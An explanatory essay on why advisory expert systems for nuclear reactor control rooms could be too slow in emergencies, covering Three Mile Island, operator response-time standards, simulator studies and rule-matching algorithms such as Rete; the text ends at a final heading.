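# Why advisory expert systems can be too slow in a crisis, and what is left for automatic control and human judgement

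## What is an advisory expert system, and why were reactors its test case?

An expert system is a computer program that reaches a diagnosis or recommendation by applying if-then rules, which its builders collect from human experts, to the facts of a situation. Much of the early work dealt with medicine, where the program suggested what might be wrong with a patient and the doctor decided what to do. A system is advisory if it works this way, recommending an action and leaving a person to decide on it and carry it out.

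In the early 1980s several American groups proposed advisory expert systems for the control rooms of nuclear power stations. The program would monitor the instruments, work out what had gone wrong and display a suggestion on a screen. A person would stay responsible for the plant, but would need time to read the suggestion, check it and carry it out before the plant changed state. Some emergencies are too fast for that, but others leave hours, including the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which prompted most of the interest in these programs.

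### Facts, rules and an inference engine

*Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Birnbaum and colleagues, 1982), a tutorial on designing expert systems, describes them as programs for problems that people generally agree are difficult and require expertise. They are also called "knowledge based" because their performance depends on the facts and heuristics (rules of thumb) that experts use.

A simple expert system keeps this knowledge apart from the machinery that applies it. One part is a store of facts about the present case, such as instrument readings. Another is the set of if-then rules. The inference engine is the general-purpose procedure that compares the facts with the rules and draws conclusions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program for a reactor contains these rules:

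1. If the reactor has shut down and the coolant pressure keeps falling, then coolant may be escaping.
2. If coolant may be escaping and the drain pipe from the relief valve is hotter than 200°F, then the relief valve is open.
3. If the relief valve is open and the pressure is below 2,205 pounds per square inch (psi), where that valve should close, then recommend closing the backup valve.

The store of facts initially holds a shutdown, a pressure of 2,000 psi and falling, and a pipe temperature of 230°F. Only rule 1 applies at first, because the other two depend on conclusions the engine has not yet reached. Rule 1 adds the fact that coolant may be escaping. Rule 2 then applies and adds the open valve, which allows rule 3 to produce the recommendation. If the pipe temperature were missing, the chain would stop after rule 1, and a well-made program would display a request for that reading.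 The engine contains nothing specific to reactors, so with different rules it could diagnose infections.

A display that shows the operator the pipe temperature only informs, whereas the three rules advise because they end in a recommendation. Automatic protection goes further and acts without asking the operator when a measured value crosses a set limit. The main example is the system that shuts a reactor down. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described the move from informing to advising as a series of fixes. Designers added displays and alarm windows to control rooms until the detail overburdened the operator, so the next step was a structured display with priorities. Better software then turned the display into a decision aid that could diagnose, analyse trends and check recovery actions, and expert systems went further in the same direction.

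The equipment that acted on the reactor was separate from the equipment that advised its operators. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed a new safety display, its staff checked how the designers had isolated the display's signals from the safety systems, so that an electrical fault could not spread between them.

### What "real time" means

An adviser in a control room has to work in real time. Laffey and colleagues defined real time in 1988 as a system's ability to guarantee a response by the end of a fixed period, whose length depends on the domain. If a process needs an answer within 30 seconds, a program that always takes 25 seconds meets the definition. A program that averages 2 seconds but occasionally needs 5 minutes does not, even though it is usually faster. A quicker processor would shorten the 5 minutes but wouldn't put a limit on the worst case.

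In *An Architecture for Real-Time Qualitative Reasoning*, Hamilton (1990) argued that researchers in a neighbouring field, where programs reason from a rough model of a device, had worked on making the reasoning fast but had done little to make it predictable. Hamilton considered predictability more important.

The definition also means that whether a program is real-time depends on the problem it is used for. A program guaranteed to answer within ten minutes would be useless for deciding whether to shut down a reactor whose pressure is climbing by the second, but easily fast enough for a leak that takes two hours to expose the fuel.

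### How a pressurised water reactor keeps cool

In *REACTOR*, which describes one of the first expert systems for reactor accidents, Nelson (1982) compared a reactor's operating crew to a doctor. The plant needs little care in normal running, but in an emergency the outcome depends on quick diagnosis and the right treatment, and a wrong diagnosis can have severe consequences. The comparison was inviting because the field had gained its early experience in medical diagnosis.

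Three Mile Island had pressurised water reactors, one of the two types in commercial service in the United States. Pumps circulate water through the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel, and high pressure keeps this water from boiling. The hot water then passes through steam generators, where it turns a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine to make electricity. This also carries heat away from the reactor, so a plant that loses its feedwater loses its normal way of getting rid of heat.

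The pressurizer, a tank connected to the coolant loop, keeps the pressure steady. It has water at the bottom and steam at the top. Its relief valve opens when the pressure climbs too high. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can close a block valve between it and the tank.

A reactor trip, or scram, is the rapid shutdown of the chain reaction by inserting the control rods. Within about a second, fission produces essentially no more heat. But the radioactive material that fission has left in the fuel keeps decaying, and just after the trip this decay heat is about 6 percent of the reactor's earlier output. It falls over hours and days, and operators can't stop it. Water therefore has to keep flowing over the fuel long after the trip, and most of what a crew has to get right in an accident concerns this water. If the coolant escapes through a broken pipe or an open valve, the event is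 a loss-of-coolant accident, and the emergency core cooling system pumps in replacement water.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was running at 97 percent power in the early morning when its feedwater pumps stopped.

| Clock time (a.m.) | Since the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00:36 | 0 | The feedwater pumps stop; the turbine shuts down within 2 seconds |
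| 4:00:44 | 8 seconds | The reactor trips; the relief valve has already opened, as designed |
| 4:00:49 | 13 seconds | Pressure is down to 2,205 psi; the relief valve should close but sticks open |
| about 4:02:30 | 2 minutes | Two emergency injection pumps start automatically, at about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| about 4:05 | 4½ minutes | An operator stops one pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
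| about 4:06 | 5½ minutes | The coolant starts to boil inside the reactor system |
| 4:11 | 10 minutes | An alarm signals high water in the sump of the containment building |
| 5:14 to 5:41 | from 1 hour 13 minutes | The crew stops all four main coolant pumps, which are shaking badly |
| about 6:15 | 2¼ hours | The water is below the top of the core |
| 6:22 | 2 hours 22 minutes | The crew closes the block valve and the leak ends |
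| 6:48 | 2¾ hours | As much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core stands uncovered |
| about 7:20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | The crew turns full injection back on, for 18 minutes |

In the first two minutes, the steps that protected the reactor were all automatic and needed no one's permission. The turbine shut down, the relief valve opened, the reactor tripped and emergency injection started, all as designed. But the relief valve then failed to close, and a pair of closed valves kept emergency feedwater out of the steam generators. An operator found and opened that pair after eight minutes. The delay added to the confusion but did not significantly affect the outcome.

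The operator then undid the protection by cutting back the two injection pumps. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of coolant left the system, more than a third of its capacity. That is an average of about 320 gallons a minute, and the pumps had been delivering roughly three times as much before the cutback. The accident would have stayed a minor nuisance for the utility if the crew had left the pumps alone, or if someone had closed the block valve in the first minutes.

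Edward Frederick cut the injection back because the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and operators had learned to treat that level as a measure of how much water the whole system contained. Their training had warned them against letting the system "go solid", meaning fill with water to the top of the pressurizer, because pressure then becomes hard to control. Frederick later testified that the rapid rise had made him think the injection was excessive. But the level no longer indicated how much water the system held. Pressure had dropped so far that water was flashing to steam in the reactor, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, making the system look fuller as the core boiled.

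Many other readings pointed to a leak. The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered about 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. Water was collecting in the sump, the temperature and pressure in the containment building were rising, and the neutron count in the core was higher than it should have been. Later the coolant pumps shook because they were pumping steam along with the water. The crew had a harmless explanation for some of these signs and never connected the rest. The relief valve or one nearby had been leaking slightly for some time, so a pipe at 198°F was normal, and Zewe attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening at the start. The crew also thought the valve had shut because a panel light had gone out, but that only meant that the electric power that opened the valve was off.

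How the leak ended is less clear than the table makes it look. At about six o'clock Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, asked in a conference call whether the block valve was shut. Someone checked and reported that it was. Frederick said in one account that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the valve, and in another that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. If Rogers or the incoming supervisor was responsible, the crew stopped the loss of coolant at the prompting of someone who had not spent two hours working from the wrong explanation.

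### Why a slow accident made the case for computer advice

Since the valve stuck within 15 seconds and the core was still under water for most of the next two hours, a correct recommendation could have arrived an hour late and still been worth having. Lathrop (1981), in *Communication and Decision Aids for Nuclear Accident Management*, called it a type of accident that the emergency plans had not anticipated, a confusing and slowly developing one. Planners had geared their work to major accidents in which events move very quickly. They had also tended to rehearse past accidents, which everyone understands well in hindsight. The uncertainty outlasted the first morning by days. Late on 30 March officials still had to think about evacuation while engineers argued over whether a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode. (It could not have.)

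Lathrop proposed settling as many decisions as possible in advance, so that people could focus on what nobody had foreseen. In one of his examples, the authorities agree beforehand to evacuate if the operators put the chance of a large release above 3 percent, with at least two hours' warning. This is an if-then rule, although Lathrop was writing about telephone calls between engineers and officials, not a computer program.

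The kind of help the operators needed depends on why they went wrong, and diagnoses differed. Pollack (1982), reporting for the New York Times news service, quoted David Cain of the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute, who blamed information overload. There had been plenty of information, he thought, and a good system for presenting it could have prevented the accident. If so, such a system would have been all the help the operators needed. Events in the control room partly support his diagnosis. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and one operator, Craig Faust, testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

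The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put more weight on understanding. It found that equipment failures had helped hide the plant's true condition and that deficient training had left the staff unprepared. A better-organized display would still have shown the pressurizer filling up, so the crew would have had the same reason to cut the injection. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at 4:45 and noticed that the level was high while the pressure was low, but he had never seen the two together and could not say what they meant. Someone in his position needs an interpretation, which an expert system was supposed to supply.

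Still, the plant's emergency procedures already contained the most useful piece of knowledge. One gave a drain-pipe temperature of 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. The three invented rules above add little to that. A program containing those rules would probably have recommended within minutes that the block valve be closed, but the crew could have dismissed this advice as they dismissed the thermometer reading, on the grounds that the pipe always ran hot.

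An expert system might even have recommended the operators' mistake, because its rules come from experts, and the operators were licensed and following their training. A programmer who had interviewed them in 1978 might well have written a rule to cut back injection whenever the pressurizer level rises quickly. Advice would have helped at Three Mile Island only if it came from people who understood this kind of leak better than the crew did, and if the crew believed it.

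### What was on the table by 1982

According to minutes of a 1982 meeting on human factors, the accident led the regulator, the NRC, to conceive the "safety parameter display system". It would show critical quantities such as pressure and temperature over time, so that the operator could understand what was happening in the reactor. *Safety parameter display systems*, a retrospective by an NRC author, dates its approval for all nuclear plants to November 1980 and gives its purpose as helping operators determine the plant's safety status quickly and reliably.

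Getting from approval to detailed requirements took another two years. Dircks (1982) recorded in *Requirements for Emergency Response Capability* that the commissioners approved a basic set of requirements on 16 July 1982. The NRC sent *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737* (1982) to every licensee on 17 December.

Industry was already developing systems that did more than display data. Pollack described a system at the Savannah River plant, which made material for nuclear weapons, that analysed the pattern of alarms after a malfunction and recommended which procedures to follow. A European system, Halo, suppressed all but the most important alarm. Utilities with Westinghouse reactors had designed a system that would give the operator the probability of a major problem. The EPRI Journal (1982), the research institute's magazine, reported that a safety display was being tested and that a more advanced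 diagnostic program, the disturbance analysis and surveillance system, was nearly ready for testing.

The National Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pittsburgh that August included two true expert systems. William Underwood of the Georgia Institute of Technology had built an experimental "consultant" that interpreted observations using a model of normal and abnormal events in a pressurised water reactor. He demonstrated it on situations from Three Mile Island.

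The other was Nelson's REACTOR, under development at the research firm EG&G Idaho. It combined two strategies for diagnosis. The event-oriented strategy was meant to identify which accident was under way, such as a broken pipe. The function-oriented strategy was meant to identify which vital function was in danger, such as the cooling of the core, and find a way to restore it whatever the cause. This second strategy matters when nobody has described the accident beforehand. To find a remedy, Nelson used response trees, which set out alternative ways of doing a job, such as bringing water to the core, so that the operator can find one that still works when some equipment has failed. (A 1983 experiment with 28 reactor operators, described in *Response tree evaluation*, did not show that such a tree improved their performance.) When the program could not determine the cause of an accident, it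 would work out what further information was needed and prompt the operator for it.

Pollack thought such systems were years away, except perhaps for training, and wrote that neither the big manufacturers nor the NRC had given them serious thought. Specialists in artificial intelligence were cautious too. In October 1981 John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of the field, wrote to the physicist Edward Teller about a proposal by Chandrasekaran, a researcher at Ohio State University, for a program to help reactor operators in emergencies. McCarthy (1981) recommended funding it and doubted that anyone in the field would soon produce a much better one.

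McCarthy objected to the program's method, however, which came from medical diagnosis and described the state of the system as a whole. A reactor program has to represent how one part affects another, for example that a stuck valve is raising the pressure in one line and so keeping a second valve from closing. It also needs quantities to tell an operator what will happen if he turns a certain valve. McCarthy suggested using the expert system to identify the stuck valve and a conventional simulation, joined to it, to calculate the consequences. The crew at Three Mile Island had misjudged a relation of this sort, between a leak, falling pressure and a rising water level. The *Draft letter for Dr. Teller's signature* (1982), written the following February to help Chandrasekaran get funding, conceded that nobody could guarantee a usable system given the state of artificial intelligence at the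 time, but said there was a fair probability of usable results.

Nobody in Pollack's story wanted a computer to run the plant, because programmers could not provide for every contingency. An adviser seemed the safe choice, but it still made people uneasy. Leo Beltracchi, a human factors engineer at the NRC, worried about "who's in control, the operator or the computer". John Gabriel of the Argonne National Laboratory did not want to be responsible for software that caused $5 billion in damage. S. Jerrold Kaplan, whose company Teknowledge sold expert systems, pointed out that a program that reproduces its experts perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes. He said the public was not ready for a computer that could be wrong without having a bug. Nobody in the story asked how long the advice would take to compute, read, check and carry out, and McCarthy's letter does not discuss it either.

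## How much time is there, and how much does advice use up?

Engineers had been working on part of this question since 1973, when an American Nuclear Society committee began drafting a standard on operators' response times. The committee wanted to settle which safety actions a designer could leave to a person and which had to be automatic, and was not thinking about computer advice.

*Safety Related Operator Action*, a study by Bott and Haas at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, traced the draft back to a "ten-minute rule", under which no required safety action could depend on an operator in the first ten minutes of an accident. Nobody had written the rule down or given a basis for it, and designers often used other figures. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the American regulator, voted against the first draft in 1974 because it wanted more automation and much longer margins, such as an hour.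 A trial version in 1976 set ten minutes for the mildest category of accident and twenty for the next. The committee admitted it had no data to justify these numbers.

The draft, ANSI-N660, applied only to "required" actions, those without which the plant would exceed its design limits. Bott and Haas found very few of these in the safety reports they examined, because most such actions were already automatic.

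### The time tests

*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) described how a designer would apply a later version of the draft. The designer starts with the time an event would take to push the plant past a design limit, then subtracts the delay before the first alarm, when the operator doesn't yet know anything is wrong. The designer also subtracts the time the safety equipment needs to take effect, because a pump has to start and its water has to arrive. The remainder is the time available to the operator.

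The designer then adds up what the operator needs. The largest item is a minimum margin after the first alarm, during which automatic equipment has to cope alone. It gives the operator time to get over the shock, check that the automatic systems have worked, diagnose the event and plan a response. Its length depends on the category of the event:

| Category | Meaning | Minimum margin |
|---|---|---|
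| Condition II | Incidents of moderate frequency | 5 minutes |
| Condition III | Infrequent incidents | 10 minutes |
| Condition IV | Limiting faults, the rarest and most severe events the plant must withstand | 20 minutes |

He adds a fixed allowance to the margin for reading the signal that calls for the action and for further diagnosis and planning. For Condition II, this allowance is one minute. He may omit it for the first sequence of actions if that sequence directly follows the margin. Finally, he adds 45 seconds for each manipulation, which covers operating a control and confirming on a light or meter that it has worked. If the total exceeds the time available, the action has to be automatic.

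Here are two invented Condition II events that each need three manipulations. They differ only in how quickly the plant reaches its limit.

| | Slower event | Faster event |
|---|---|---|
| Start of event to design limit | 12 min | 10 min |
| Delay before the first alarm | 30 s | 30 s |
| Delay in the equipment | 2 min 30 s | 2 min 30 s |
| **Time available** | **9 min** | **7 min** |
| Minimum margin | 5 min | 5 min |
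| Fixed allowance | 1 min | 1 min |
| Three manipulations | 2 min 15 s | 2 min 15 s |
| **Time needed** | **8 min 15 s** | **8 min 15 s** |
| Result | Passes with 45 s to spare | Fails by 1 min 15 s |

The designer can leave the slower event to the operator but has to automate the response to the faster one. Even without the fixed allowance, the operator would have 15 seconds too little to respond to the faster event. If the slower event belonged to Condition III, its response would also have to be automated, because the ten-minute margin alone is longer than the nine minutes available.

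The category can affect the required time more than the operator's actions do. Beare and colleagues estimated that the margin and the fixed allowance make up 30 to 80 percent of the time the draft requires for most sequences of actions, and they called both values arbitrary.

### Adding advice to the sum

Neither the draft standard nor the Oak Ridge study included computer advice in this calculation. The extension below adds it, using invented numbers.

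Let *D* be the time a crew needs to diagnose an event and plan its response without help, and *d* the time it still needs for this once it has the advice. The program takes a time *c* to compute the advice, and the crew takes *r* to read it and *k* to check it against the instruments. Advice speeds up the response only if

*D* − *d* > *c* + *r* + *k*

Suppose that diagnosis takes four minutes without advice and one minute with it, so the advice saves 180 seconds. If computing takes 20 seconds, reading 30 and checking 90, using the advice takes 140 seconds and the crew gains 40. If computing takes 90 seconds, the total rises to 210 and the crew would have been 30 seconds faster alone. A faster computer reduces only the computing time, *c*, so even if the program answered instantly, this crew would still spend two minutes reading and checking.

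The calculation slightly understates the program's benefit, since a crew can continue its own diagnosis while the computer works. But it also assumes that the advice is right. If the advice is right with probability *p*, and the crew's check catches every mistake, the average saving is *p*(*D* − *d*), while the time the advice uses up stays the same. With the first set of numbers, the program has to be right at least 78 percent of the time (140 divided by 180) to save any time on average.

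This condition about speed matters when the crew would reach the right answer by itself but might reach it too late. That was not the difficulty at Three Mile Island.

Even an adviser that met this condition would not have helped a designer pass the draft's test. The margin depended only on the category of the event, so the designer had to allow the same 5, 10 or 20 minutes with a perfect adviser as without one.

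### What the operators did in the simulator

To find out how long crews take to deal with malfunctions, Beare and colleagues recorded 24 groups of operators from three utilities as they handled ten simulated ones in a full-scale replica of a control room. The simulated plant was a boiling water reactor, in which the water boils in the reactor vessel. Most groups had four members, and nearly all the participants held operating licences. The exercises were part of their regular refresher training, and nobody told them which malfunction was coming.

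A computer logged every switch and meter. The researchers measured the time from the first sign of trouble, usually an alarm, to the group's first significant action in response. This time included noticing the alarm, checking other instruments, working out what was wrong and reaching the control.

| Simulated event | Category | Typical first response | 95th percentile | Draft margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
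| Feedwater controller failure | II | 12 s | 69 s | 300 s |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | II | 7 s | 57 s | 300 s |
| Feedwater pump trip | II | 10 s | 55 s | 300 s |
| Turbine trip | II | 17 s | 54 s | 300 s |
| Condenser tube leak | II | 75 s | 322 s | 300 s |
| Radioactivity in the cooling water | II | 112 s | 297 s | 300 s |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | II | 185 s | 387 s | 300 s |
| Loss of off-site power | III | 12 s | 55 s | 600 s |
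| Relief valve failure | III | 89 s | 350 s | 600 s |
| Fuel damage | IV | 7 s | 22 s | 1,200 s |

The typical value is a geometric mean, which a few very slow responses distort less than they would an ordinary average. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95 percent of groups should respond. The draft's committee had recommended using the 95th percentile because a design has to suit slow crews as well as average ones.

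Most of the times are well inside the margins, but two of the Condition II events exceed theirs. The excess for the condenser leak matters little, because the researchers read the percentiles from curves fitted to the data, and the slowest group on record took 299 seconds, one second under the limit. They attribute much of the delay to the operators having to find out which of four condensers was leaking. In the loss of vacuum, four groups did take longer than five minutes. But the times were measured from the start of the malfunction, whose first sign was a slow fall on the meter for the plant's electrical output, and all but one of the groups acted before any alarm sounded.

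The draft gave operators more time for more severe events, on the theory that such events are more stressful and less familiar, but measured response times did not rise with severity. Groups responded to fuel damage, the only event in the most severe category, as quickly as to any other. They were fast when the alarm was specific and the response was simple and well known, and slow when they had to look for the cause. Beare and colleagues added that familiarity depends more on training than on how often an event happens. Every operator knew the large loss-of-coolant accident from training, though none had seen one at a working plant.

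Three severe events are too few to show whether stress would slow a crew down, as the researchers acknowledged, and a simulator can't reproduce the fear of a real accident. The exercises also probably made the groups look faster than a crew on an ordinary shift. The operators expected something to go wrong at any minute, most groups had four people although two or three usually ran a reactor, and the clock stopped when the quickest member acted.

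The quick events leave little time for advice. In six of the ten, 95 percent of groups should have acted within about a minute, and the typical group took between 7 and 17 seconds. Even instant advice could have been late if the operator needed 20 seconds to read and check it.

Sometimes even the operators were too slow. When the feedwater controller failed, one group switched to manual control after four seconds, before the alarm had sounded, and had nothing further to do. Eight other groups failed to control the water level in time, and the reactor tripped automatically.

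The four slower events leave more room for advice, because the operators spent their time looking for something. In the relief valve failure, someone had to leave the main control board and read a temperature recorder on a back panel to find out which valve was open. A program connected to that recorder could have identified the valve at once. But if the crew insisted on checking the advice at the back panel, someone would still have to walk there, and most of the time saved would be lost.

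### Quick responses and missed steps

A group can act quickly at first and still leave out later steps. Beare and colleagues also counted omissions, meaning control actions that the written procedure required unconditionally but the group never took. There were 33 in 614 opportunities, or 5.4 percent, roughly ten times the general rate in the handbook that analysts used to estimate human error.

The figure includes some missed actions that were minor housekeeping, and the researchers counted one skipped step as three or four omissions if it involved three or four switches. The rate also varied widely between utilities, from none in 74 opportunities at one to 10.4 percent at another.

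Faster groups missed fewer steps than slower ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. But the events that drew the fastest responses tended to have more omissions. Beare and colleagues suspected that operators handled these events from memory and consulted the written procedure only in the slower ones, but had not recorded when anyone opened a procedure. If they were right, a program might help more with the steps after the first action than with the diagnosis before it. It could show which steps remained, and the crew could take the first action without waiting for it.

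### Operators act before they have finished diagnosing

The draft's time tests assume that an operator recovers from the shock, identifies the accident, finds the right procedure and then carries it out. Beare and colleagues used this model to design their exercises but considered it incomplete, and probably wrong for some events. Earlier interviews with licensed operators and records of real incidents had shown that operators often respond to symptoms before they have thoroughly diagnosed the event, then watch how the plant reacts to help them work out what is wrong. Operators also had to memorise the immediate actions for various alarms, so they often performed these before opening the procedure.

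This weakens the case for advice as a way of saving time. In the inequality above, diagnosis comes before any action, and advice shortens it. If the operator acts on the first alarm, there is no delay to shorten, and the advice arrives while he is already watching the effect of his action. By then the useful advice may be to undo that action, as it would have been at Three Mile Island once the operator had cut back the emergency injection.

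A time test could not have detected that mistake. Closing the block valve takes one manipulation, so even with the 20-minute margin for the most severe category, the draft would have required about 21 minutes to be available. The water took more than two hours to fall below the top of the core, so the crew failed despite having far more time than the draft required. Bott and Haas noted that the draft specified time for completing required actions correctly and did not attempt to deal with the consequences of incorrect actions.

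Beare and colleagues accepted giving operators a time margin, since "the absence of sufficient time insures failure". But they thought a different clause of the draft mattered more. It required the plant to display information clearly and when the operator needed it, so that he could recognise "without significant diagnosis" that he had to act. Meeting this requirement also removes much of the work that an expert system was supposed to do.

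### From the draft to the present rules

The draft became an official standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, when the American Nuclear Society published *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* in 1984. A second edition followed in 1994. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014) gave its figures in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* and traced them to simulator measurements by the American power industry. The margins were still 5, 10 and 20 minutes, but the fixed allowance was now 1, 3 or 5 minutes, depending on the category, and each manipulation counted as one minute instead of 45 seconds. A single manipulation therefore needed 7, 14 or 26 minutes in all. The slower event in the invented example above would need exactly the nine minutes available.

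So the scale by severity had survived, although the Oak Ridge exercises had provided no support for it. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and track the times a plant relies on.

The NRC's *Item B-17* records that the agency considered imposing a time criterion of its own, taking up the issue in 1978 and estimating the benefits in 1982. The staff assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. They thought a closer analysis might change the result by a factor of ten or a hundred. They put the cost at $72 million and gave the issue medium priority. In 2000 the NRC closed it with no new requirements, because it judged that better operator training, plant-specific simulators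 and symptom-based emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. Symptom-based procedures tell a crew how to respond to what it sees without first having to identify the accident.

Utilities still had to justify any plan to replace an automatic action with a manual one. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a case at the Salem plant in New Jersey. After a loss of coolant, the plant's emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank, and the operators have to switch them to another supply before the tank runs low. The approved switchover involved more than ten manual actions, which would take more than seven and a half minutes at 45 seconds each. In 1996 the utility changed the procedure and assumed that the crew would have 11.3 minutes after a small break. The NRC found too little evidence that this was enough if a particular valve failed to close automatically. The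 plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so no crew had tried the switchover under those conditions. The utility had also not considered how long the operators would need to recover from a mistake.

Under the current NRC (2016) guidance for reviewers, from December 2016, a utility has to show that the time available for a manual action exceeds the time required, with a margin for uncertainty. The guidance doesn't set a number of minutes for each category. The utility breaks the task into parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking a valve, and estimates the time for each. One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible error. The utility then tests its crews in a simulator, and every crew has to finish within the time available, with the margin included. If the utility can't make the manual action work,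 it should consider automation.

The guidance accepts the ANSI/ANS-58.8 method for breaking down a task but warns that the standard's time intervals may be inaccurate for modern control rooms, because engineers validated them on analog controls. A plant with an advisory program could presumably count reading and checking the advice as parts of the task. The simulator would then show whether the advice saves or loses time, which the fixed margins of 1982 could not show.

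In this guidance, 30 minutes is a threshold for closer review, not a ban on early action. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than about 30 minutes, the NRC's reviewers expect the utility to check its estimates by at least two methods. Actions with more spare time are still reviewed.

Elsewhere, the convention is not to rely on operators for the first 30 minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says a plant's safety systems should keep it within safe limits for about the first half hour without relying on an operator. South Korean safety analyses of accidents other than a loss of coolant likewise assume that the operator does nothing for 30 minutes, whatever the accident's category.

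Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, argued that this assumption is too cautious. One of their examples is a break in the line that lets water out of the coolant system for cleaning. The Korean plants were modelled on an American plant, whose safety analysis the NRC allowed to assume that an operator would act after 10 minutes. The Korean analysis assumed 30 minutes for the same break. The longer delay makes the consequences worse because, in the calculation, the line leaks for another 20 minutes.

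## Why do rule-based programs fall behind fast events?

The computing time *c* was fixed in the calculation above. In a rule-based program it rarely is, because it depends on how many facts the program holds and how many of them have just changed. Both numbers tend to rise in an emergency.

### The recognise-act cycle

A rule-based program runs in a loop. Forgy, in *Rete* (1982), set out the steps for OPS5, a language for writing rules:

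1. **Match.** The program compares the conditions of its rules with the facts in its working memory and lists every rule whose conditions hold, along with the facts that satisfy them.
2. **Conflict resolution.** It picks one entry from the list. If the list is empty, it stops.
3. **Act.** It carries out that rule's actions, which may add, change or delete facts, and goes back to step 1.

The three invented reactor rules given at the start take three passes through this loop to reach their recommendation, because each rule supplies the fact that the next one requires.

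Most of the time goes on matching. Forgy reported that some systems spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on it. The reason is that the conditions of a rule usually have to fit each other as well as the facts. Take another invented rule:

- if the panel shows valve V closed,
- and pipe P drains valve V,
- and pipe P is hotter than 200°F,
- then suspect that valve V is stuck open.

To match one rule, the program has to find a valve, a drain connection and a temperature that belong together. With 50 facts in memory, each of the three conditions has 50 candidates, which makes 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000 combinations. A hundred such rules give up to 12.5 million, and a program that stores no match results between cycles has to test them all again each time. If the computer tests a million combinations a second, one cycle takes 12.5 seconds and a chain of three cycles takes over half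 a minute. With 100 facts, a single cycle takes 100 seconds, and OPS5 programs typically held several hundred objects.

This is an upper limit. Even a crude program would reject most of the combinations early, because a temperature can't stand in for a valve.

### How Rete saves work

Forgy's matching algorithm, Rete, goes much further by storing partial matches. Before the program runs, a compiler turns the rules into a network of small tests. The first tests check one fact at a time, for example whether it is a temperature and exceeds 200°F. Facts that pass move on to joining tests, which check whether two facts belong together. Each joining test keeps a list of everything that has reached it from either side. Rules with conditions in common share the tests for them.

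Suppose the 50 facts are 20 closed valves, 20 drain connections and 10 temperatures. The network pairs each valve with its drain pipe once and stores the 20 pairs, which stay valid because the plumbing doesn't change. When a thermometer moves from 198°F to 230°F, the network receives two messages, one deleting the old reading and one adding the new. The deletion stops at the 200°F test, which the old reading had never passed. The new reading passes, and the network compares it with the 20 stored pairs to find its valve, so this rule takes 20 comparisons instead of 125,000.

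The saving depends on most facts staying the same from one cycle to the next. Forgy wrote that the set of objects "must change relatively slowly" for the algorithm to be worth using. A deletion normally goes through the same tests as an addition, so changing a fact, which means deleting the old version and adding the new one, takes twice the work of adding one. If all the facts changed in every cycle, the program would spend about half its matching time removing stored matches it had never reused.

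This condition is easy to meet when only the rules change the facts, because a single rule changes very little. Le and Homeier pointed out in *Portable Inference Engine* that sensors, by contrast, can change much of the memory between one cycle and the next. A serious accident causes changes on that scale. During the burst of alarms at Three Mile Island, a program fed by the plant's instruments would have had the most matching to do just when the crew most needed an answer.

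Le and Homeier of the Aerospace Corporation proposed extending CLIPS, a rule language from NASA, so that it matched fewer rules. Their design grouped rules under goals, kept one goal active at a time and updated only that goal's part of the rule-matching network. A program checking a car's battery would ignore incoming data from the engine. They expected their version to run slower than ordinary CLIPS when no outside data arrived, but to lose speed more gradually as the data flow grew. They were still building it and had no measurements.

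The drawback is that the program must have the right goal. At Three Mile Island, a program whose active goal was to control the pressurizer's water level would have ignored the containment sump, just as the crew did.

BRCommunity's *The RETE Algorithm*, a trade article, says that Forgy's later version, Rete II, is better at handling large amounts of data and rapid change.

### Keeping up with a space telescope

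In 1988 Laffey, Weitzenkamp and colleagues at Lockheed described L\*STAR in *Intelligent Real-Time Monitoring*. The program monitored signals from the Hubble Space Telescope before its launch. Ground staff had close to 5,000 measurements to follow, and L\*STAR was meant to help those at the consoles.

L\*STAR avoided pattern matching at run time by using a preprocessor to write out a separate copy of each general rule for every object it could apply to. The valve rule above would become 20 rules, each naming one valve and one pipe. Rules that mentioned several objects could multiply into very many copies, which Laffey and colleagues admitted looked poor in theory but found to work well in practice. The drawback was that general rules could not refer to an object that appeared only after the program had started, though this is tolerable for a telescope or a reactor, whose parts are known beforehand.

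The program also limited how much data it processed and how often it checked its rules. A separate process received the data, smoothed it where requested and passed on a measurement only if it had changed by more than a set amount. The program checked some rules at fixed intervals, others only when one of their measurements changed, and others only when it needed them to reach a goal. With these measures, it ran close to 1,000 rules a second on a VAX 8650 and comfortably handled the 200 or so data changes that arrived each second.

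Such a program can still fall behind. Suppose it can complete 1,000 rule checks a second and each change requires four. At 200 changes a second, it has 800 checks to do and keeps up. If a fault raises the flow to 500 changes a second, it has 2,000 checks to do each second and completes only half of them. After ten seconds it has ten seconds of work waiting, and the backlog keeps growing as long as the flow stays that high. Laffey and colleagues wrote that L\*STAR ran under the "illusion" of being fast enough for any combination of data, and that they could not guarantee it would handle a series of catastrophic events.

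### Why the worst case matters more than the average

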